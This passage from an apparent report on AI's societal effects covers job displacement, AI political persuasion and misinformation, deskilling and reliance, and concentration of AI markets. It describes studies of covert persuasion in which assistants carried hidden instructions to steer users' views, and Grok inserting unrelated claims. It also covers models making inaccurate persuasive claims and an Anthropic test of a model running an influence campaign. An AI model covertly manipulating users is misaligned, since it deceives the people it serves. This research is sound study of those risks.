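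These explanations fit 2022 better than 2026. SIEPR finds that, with additional controls, the decline in entry-level employment only becomes notable in 2024. By then, AI was far more capable and more widely used. The gap then kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. AI therefore probably accounts for some of the later decline, but nobody has measured how much.

### Layoffs and the next recession

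Few employers have openly replaced staff with AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off around 1.6 million people a month in total. The number is not rising steadily either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 such cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

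The count could be too low because it leaves out firms that stop hiring or do not replace people who leave. It may also include firms that blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, for example because they hired too many people during the pandemic, which would make it too high. Goldman Sachs' economists therefore also estimate the effect with a model. *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) puts the net loss at roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the year to April, enough to raise the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. By June the estimate was about 11,000 a month.

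Building data centres, by contrast, creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to them has grown by 319,000 more than the general trend since 2022. But those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few marketing staff or graphic designers can easily move into them.

In Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026), Goldman's economists describe a labour market with little hiring and little firing, which they expect to last another year. They do not find the low number of layoffs very reassuring, because people have mostly lost jobs to automation during recessions. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not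 recover.

Goldman economist Joseph Briggs also studied 25 occupations that technology had disrupted. For each percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in these occupations fell an extra 4% over five years. If AI follows this pattern, several years of capability gains could lead to layoffs within a few months of a downturn, which would deepen the recession.

People who have lost jobs since 2025 in occupations exposed to AI took about a month longer to find work than others who lost jobs, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to a Goldman analysis described in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In earlier waves of automation, such workers' earnings grew more slowly for years after they lost their jobs.

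Older workers have more trouble recovering after they lose a job in an exposed occupation, although younger people have a harder time getting hired into one. Among workers displaced from these occupations, those aged 35 and over took five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and younger ones took three weeks longer. So far, the pressure on pay mostly affects people who have to change jobs. Neither the ADP nor the Danish data show that AI has lowered the pay of those who stay.

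### If AI can do nearly every task

Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace up to 9% of American workers. The bank's *How will AI impact the labor market* translates this into 15 million people over ten years, comparable to the upheaval of the late 1990s and early 2000s. That is about 125,000 people a month, less than a tenth of ordinary monthly layoffs.

The estimate relies on history for both the number of jobs lost and the pace of the losses. It combines the 15% productivity gain with the number of jobs that earlier technologies displaced for each point of productivity. This ratio is uncertain, and in January the same 15% gain produced an estimate of only 6–7%. The estimate also assumes that the change takes a decade. The shock could be severe, even without superhuman AI or the automation of every task, if firms displaced the same 15 million people in two years. That would add 625,000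 a month to ordinary layoffs, and many of these people would be looking for similar work at the same time.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Nothing in the data up to late 2026 resembles this, though his period runs until 2030. He has since described a more hopeful possibility, that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". Whether employment holds up in that case depends heavily on demand. If AI cuts the labour per unit by 90%, the earlier formula becomes 0.1^(1 − e), so employment falls by 68% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triples at 1.5. Demand is unlikely to stay elastic through such a large fall in price, as Bessen's industries show.

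Economists disagree more deeply about what happens when AI can do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. The case for optimism rests partly on bottlenecks, the tasks that still need a person. If a hospital still needs someone to examine patients and take responsibility for decisions, cheap AI for everything else makes that person more valuable, and wages can rise even as the number of human tasks shrinks. This helps most workers only if there is enough of the remaining work for everyone. Otherwise displaced workers would compete for the same few jobs and push down pay.

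A further argument uses comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should specialise in the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 contracts or 10 lessons, and an hour of a person's time can produce either one contract or one lesson. AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 contracts for each lesson, whereas the person gives up only one. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to use it for contracts and let people teach.

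By this argument, people could find work, but the work might not pay well. A school would pay a teacher no more for an hour's lesson than the price of the tenth of an hour of computing that could replace it. If computing costs $500 an hour, the teacher can earn at most $50 an hour. If the price falls to $5, the limit is 50 cents an hour.

Low wages would matter less if all other prices fell as far. In the example, an hour's wage still buys a lesson, however low it falls. But homes and food require land and energy, which do not become abundant just because computing does, and data centres would compete for both. A teacher who earned 50 cents an hour could not afford the rent, even though they could afford plenty of lessons and contracts.

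The effect on wages depends on how scarce computing remains and how much work people reserve for other people, by law or by preference. These conditions can change quickly, so wages could rise for a long time and still fall later. While people still do a few tasks that have no substitute, each improvement in AI may raise their pay. If AI becomes able to do those tasks too, the cost of running a machine limits what anyone will pay a person, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the computers, land and energy.

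## False content, persuasion and trust in public information

Unlike job losses, false or slanted content does not depend on many firms adopting AI. But it does large harm only if someone makes it, people see it, it changes their minds, and enough of them then vote differently or stop trusting public information. AI has helped with the first step far more than with the others.

### Making content and getting it seen

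The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-generated ads before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Spending on them exceeded $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). The project considers even this "almost certainly" too low, because it is hard to tell when an ad uses AI. Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reports that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11".

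People often fail to recognise AI-generated content. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes and mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. AI can also write propaganda that is about as persuasive as professional propaganda. In an experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written text raised agreement by 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda.

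But distributing content often costs more than making it. Most of a political ad's budget normally goes to airtime or screen space, and AI does not make either cheaper. Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classed as AI-generated. Detection tools surely miss some, but AI would still be a minor source if the true share were several times higher. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little evidence that people had shared the content widely.

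Influence operations can avoid the cost of distribution by placing stories in outlets that already have an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write news stories under their names. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives tried to place almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and that some legitimate outlets published them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also lists influence operations among the misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Such reports cover only misuse of a company's own models, so they would not include an operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

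AI might also run a network of fake accounts, with invented people who post, reply and support one another. Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026, could run an influence campaign. The model did better than earlier ones but still needed people to direct most of the steps, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the test. It could not manage such a network or coordinate its posts by itself, though stronger models released since then may be able to. The version with full safety training refused the task.

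### How far a conversation can change minds

Researchers know most about the third step because they can test it in experiments. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Before and after the chat, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive chat.

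On average, a chat lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Chatting was also more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation, so this point is not settled. The two teams agree more closely about tailoring a message to its reader, which many people fear most. In the British experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

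Facts, or statements that sounded like facts, persuaded people most. Models that the researchers told to supply information and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to the person's moral values made them less persuasive than the simple instruction did.

The team then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Overall, 81% were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive set-ups, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

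False claims do not necessarily make a model more persuasive. When researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. Errors made without that instruction look like a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible.

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100. According to Scientific American, similar experiments found larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and the largest, more than ten points, among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed legalising psychedelic drugs.

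404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports one researcher's suggestion that Americans had already heard most of the arguments about the candidates. If so, persuasion would be weakest in the most heavily covered contests and strongest in local races and referendums, where a few votes can also matter more. In all three countries, models made more false claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

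A 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2.

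AI's advantage over the debaters seems to be speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Listeners barely noticed errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up. Someone who uses AI to persuade therefore neither gains nor loses much by making false claims, so the audience does little to keep them accurate.

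Most of the effect fades within months:

| Experiment | People | Effect straight after | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 responses, UK | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after one month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Over 2,300, US | 2–3 points | About a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 surveyed again | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

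In the last experiment, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A conversation in January would therefore do little to help a candidate in November, though one in the final week before the election might help.

AI's effect on what people do can differ from its effect on what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions or give to the groups behind them. Talking to AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while its effect on behaviour was mainly among existing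 supporters. This suggests that campaigns seeking signatures will find AI most useful for getting their supporters to act. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the experiments did not test voting.

### Why the effect shrinks outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. A campaign has to get people to listen first. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Across a population, roughly

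average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

In two experiments, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video once each had people's attention. They estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. But a campaign cannot buy millions of conversations as easily as it can buy millions of ad views. If 2% of voters had a chatbot conversation that moved them by 10 points, average opinion would move by only 0.2 points.

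A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, and could secretly instruct it to steer its users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to an assistant the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

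The single open chat moved opinion about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations). If people had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open chat would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by one point, which could easily be chance.

Limited reach explains only part of the gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so limited reach cut the effect by about half. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people reached, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open chat. The message itself was also weaker. It was usually a passing remark, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

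The experiment made persuasion easier than usual in some ways. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. They also added news items and suggested questions about the economy, yet 40% of the group never encountered the message. But the instructions were restrained, and nobody had trained the models to persuade. A company could push harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even in this experiment, people whose assistant had hidden instructions rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The interference was obvious in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

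### Elections and chatbots as news sources

None of the documented campaigns shows that AI has decided a national election. Counts of AI-made ads before the 2026 midterms measure how much campaigns produced and spent, not how many votes changed. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, and there is little reason to expect an AI-made video to do much better than a filmed one. An effect that small could still decide a close race and would be very hard to detect afterwards.

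Voters also consult chatbots on their own initiative. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds that Americans mostly ask Claude for political information rather than recommendations, and that they ask more often near elections. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

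Chatbots make many mistakes about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers from four leading chatbots. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, and 20% of the answers contained major factual errors, including outdated information. Newer models may do better, and people who don't ask a chatbot often rely on a quick search or a friend's opinion rather than a careful newspaper. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to AI raised people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

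As more voters consult chatbots, campaigns have a reason to influence the answers. Xinhua describes CampSight, a service from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks chatbots' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources chatbots cite. Influencing chatbots could be more effective than flooding social media, because a false claim that gets into a chatbot's sources reaches people when they want the answer. Nobody has yet measured how often such attempts work.

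### Are the fears overblown?

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. In their view, demand and attention, rather than supply, limit misinformation. Even before generative AI, the internet held more false stories than anyone could read, and most people see few of them because they get their news mainly from established outlets. The minority who seek out false stories already have plenty, so new ones would mostly compete for the same readers. More realistic fakes would not change much either, since crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them.

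Much of the later evidence supports this argument. AI-made content is a small part of what people flag as misleading, tailoring messages adds little to their effect, and a chatbot conveyed little of its message even to people who used it every week.

But the argument works best for content that people come across and can scroll past. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention, and will probably get a direct answer instead of a page of competing headlines. Before AI, only humans could hold such persuasive conversations, so campaigns could afford relatively few of them. AI has removed that limit on supply. Elections account for half a percent of conversations, so this exception to the sceptics' argument is still small, but it will grow if asking a chatbot becomes the usual way to learn about politics. Heavy personal use of chatbots, including as companions, could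 also make people trust them more.

Distrust can spread even when nobody believes a fake. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon thinks AI is unlikely to shape election results much in the near future, but warns that it could steadily erode trust in institutions. Demand and attention offer less protection against this, because a person who never watches a fake video may still hear that convincing fakes exist and start to doubt real ones.

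A politician can exploit that doubt by calling a genuine recording fake, and researchers call the benefit the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) measured it in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The false denial won back some support when the report was in writing but not when it was a video.

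That result is reassuring about video, but the experiments took place before AI could make convincing video cheaply, so people may now find the same denial more believable. Asking a chatbot may not help voters work out whether a video is real. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots on false claims about elections. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories, such as those about rigged voting machines. But most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves.

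## Reliance on AI for judgement, learning and company

People rely on AI for judgement, learning and company as well as for facts. This can help them now but leave them worse off later, because skills and relationships need practice. A doctor who lets software point out suspicious growths gets less practice at finding them. A student who asks AI for the solution skips the work that would have taught the method, and someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may call friends less often.

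Reliance on AI becomes a societal risk when most of a profession or age group depends on the same few systems, because fewer people can then notice a fault, do the work themselves during an outage or train their successors.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The software marks suspected growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not others.

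The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth. The margin of error is wide, and the drop could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to expect an alert and looked less carefully without one. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping. If so, the doctors' attention declined more than their knowledge, and their attention might recover quickly.

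But other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Doctors also did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, though these were too rare for a precise comparison.

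A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its starting rate.

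The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The effect may not be inevitable either, as *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had AI for three years and detection in the other rooms did not decline. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

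Beginners may lose more than experts, because they might never acquire a skill at all. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial in which Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which is the skill they would need to check an AI's code. One task is weak evidence of what people learn over a year at work. But if the pattern holds, it would add to the effect of the fall in entry-level hiring, because firms would train fewer juniors and each would learn less.

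### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Leaving the final decision to a person guards against AI's mistakes only if that person notices them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Bengio and colleagues write that people in aviation and similar work overlook problems the machine fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. There is evidence of the same bias in medical diagnosis with AI.

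In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions by hand to control the errors. Each participant checked ten figures. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, and the results cover the other seven, four of which were wrong.

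Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The extra effort made them more willing to agree with the machine. They missed more errors than the other participants but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66%. This willingness to agree could still do harm in tasks where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, such as checking for tumours.

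Attitudes to AI mattered more. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate even though they rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more careful either. This is hard to reconcile with other research, cited by Bengio and colleagues, which found that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it.

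Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required knowledge of emissions reporting rules to spot. As AI improves, more of its remaining errors may be of the harder kind, and checkers will need expertise that they may have stopped practising by then. However, the participants were online workers rather than professionals, and because all of them saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better without any.

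Automation bias can do more damage when many people use the same system. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people working alone made fairly random errors, while people correcting a machine's suggestions made more systematic ones. If loan officers misjudge applicants in different ways, someone turned down by one bank may succeed at the next, but if they all accept advice from the same flawed model, that person may be turned down everywhere.

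Employers can test their staff from time to time, or run "reliance drills" to find out who accepts AI output without checking it. They can also hold individuals more accountable for decisions. These measures use up some of the time that AI saves, and people often hand work to AI for convenience.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Education has better evidence than most fields, because researchers can randomise who gets AI and then test what people have learned. Three trials reported in 2026 still had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI) covers schools in Sierra Leone, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) covers remedial mathematics in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) covers a large American public university. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.26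 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Students | Use of AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Teacher-led lessons, in pairs, for about 15 hours over eight weeks | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils below grade level in 18 schools | Daily remedial sessions for two years, with help from the tutor if pupils asked | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year in mathematics |
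| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates | Access to a tutor built into the course | −0.37 SD in final grades |

In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goal of each lesson, wrote questions to start pupils' conversations with Google's Gemini, and led a class discussion afterwards. Pupils mainly sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training, so training alone does not explain the gain. But the AI classes also had tablets or computers and a new lesson structure, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the AI. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most, so wider use could increase inequality between pupils.

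The Tennessee pupils had a teacher and scheduled time too, but they had to ask the tutor, Khanmigo, for help, and they mostly didn't. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, and pupils mostly replied with a word or two. Their gains were about what researchers would expect from the same practice platform without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers 0.14 SD, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. That is a fair estimate of what the whole programme can do, but it does not show that the tutor contributed much.

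At the university, students with access to the tutor were much less active on the course's online platform, by 0.90 SD. Their grades also fell, which suggests that learning from the tutor did not make up for the lost activity. The drop in grades was 0.37 SD when comparing sections of the same course and 0.29 SD across all courses, though the second figure falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Students who were the first in their families to attend college seem to have lost more.

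The three trials differ in age group, country and measure of learning, so comparing them cannot show how much supervision alone matters. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) provides evidence that AI tutoring can improve learning at universities. It reports a gain of 0.32 SD, measured mostly in supervised paper exams. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses, so the trial is closer to the Sierra Leone trial than to a general offer of access.

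Restricting what an AI tutor will do is a less certain remedy. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it, while a version limited to guidance avoided the harm. But in *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke report that AI access raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students, and that unrestricted access worked better than restricted access. Those students were paid for good exam results, so they had a reason to use the AI's answers to learn.

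A teacher's use of AI can also affect students who don't use it themselves. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI saved teachers time, but students found the lessons less interesting and felt less motivated to learn.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are designed to engage people emotionally, often by playing a friend or partner. Bengio and colleagues report that some have tens of millions of active users. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity, followed by passing time and reducing stress, then companionship. Some people also become attached to ordinary assistants they first used for work.

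An AI companion could reduce a person's loneliness in the short term but increase it over a year. Talking to it is easier than keeping up a friendship because it is always available and needs nothing in return, so people may put less effort into their friendships and end up with fewer friends. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Heavy use and loneliness could also be linked because lonely people use companions more.

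OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. About 0.07%, or 490,000, showed signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. These figures show how many vulnerable people a single company's product reaches, but not that ChatGPT caused the crises, since many people would have had one anyway.

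News organisations have reported cases of psychosis and suicide among chatbot users. Bengio and colleagues call the cases isolated and find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness. But chatbots could plausibly make a mental illness worse, because they tend to agree with their users, and some research finds that they encourage delusional thinking instead of challenging it. People with existing mental health problems also seem to use AI more heavily, so those most at risk may get the most exposure.

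Chatbots built for mental health care can also help. They produce small to moderate improvements in how people manage depression, and they are available at night, when therapists usually aren't. General chatbots are less dependable. In one evaluation, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reliably refused to answer the most dangerous questions about suicide methods, but they responded differently to less explicit ones, such as the easiest way to buy a gun in the United States.

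### When delegation is worth the loss

People have always handed skills over to tools, and they rarely want them back. Satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their way, but most drivers gladly accept that. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Both those who worry about losing skills to tools and those who don't can cite this example, because forgetting the skills may have done the accountants little harm until the software was gone.

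Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led that study, thinks generative AI is different because it automates thinking and interpretation. This matters most when people have to check its output. A driver who cannot read a map can still see that a route leads into a lake, but a doctor who never learned to read a scan cannot tell when the software's result is wrong.

Whether delegation pays also depends on how often the tool is available. For colonoscopy, the average change in detection is roughly

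change = a × g − (1 − a) × l

where a is the share of colonoscopies with AI, g is the gain in those, and l is the loss in the rest, both measured against the rate before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If the loss without AI is six points, doctors find more adenomas overall once they use AI in more than 43% of colonoscopies.

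However, the unaided doctors in those trials may already have come to rely on AI. If they had also lost six points, the real gain from AI is only 2.1 points, and AI has to be available 74% of the time to make up for the loss. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, no amount of AI use would have made up for the loss.

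Following the same people for years would give better data, but Bengio and colleagues find little research of this kind. A trial could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, test them all without it at regular intervals, then take it away and measure how long any lost skill takes to return. A loss that disappears within weeks would be worth accepting for better care. If it remained after a year, hospitals would need to schedule regular practice without AI.

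Beginners have no earlier skill to recover, so they need a separate study comparing those who train with AI and those who train without it. The most useful test would be whether they can find errors in an AI's work several years later. For companion chatbots, researchers would have to randomise access, then measure participants' friendships and time spent with other people, as well as asking how lonely they feel.

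## Concentration of economic and political power

If a handful of companies supplied most of the AI in a society, they could set its price, choose whom to serve and influence the advice and news that people rely on it for. Political power can become concentrated in a different way, when a ruler or a small group uses AI to do without the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose cooperation they would otherwise need. Either can happen without the other, since a government could build a police state with cheap models from many competing suppliers, and a country with one dominant AI company could still hold fair elections.

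### Why a few firms may dominate

Developing a leading model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little. The largest firm can therefore spread its costs over the most customers and undercut smaller rivals, as in water supply and other natural monopolies. The cost of entry also keeps rising. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how small groups might use AI to seize power, cites an estimate that developing a frontier model costs 2.5 times more each year.

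Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It can afford this because it already has customers: its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A newcomer would have to raise similar sums before it sold anything.

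The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. One company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The largest American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, own most of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Because Google competes in chips, cloud services and models, a company that rents Google's computers to run its own model is paying a competitor.

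Most of this computing capacity probably does not go to the most capable models, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. Challengers could in principle rent some of the rest, but mostly from the same cloud companies.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives cloud providers' market shares for the third quarter of 2026, using data from Synergy Research Group. Customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier.

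| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Cloud revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | $46.0 billion |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | $33.2 billion |
| Google | 13% | 16% | $30.7 billion |

The three leaders hold 61% of the market, about the same as a year ago. Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has 3% and Anthropic has 2%, and both entered Synergy's top ten for the first time.

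Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

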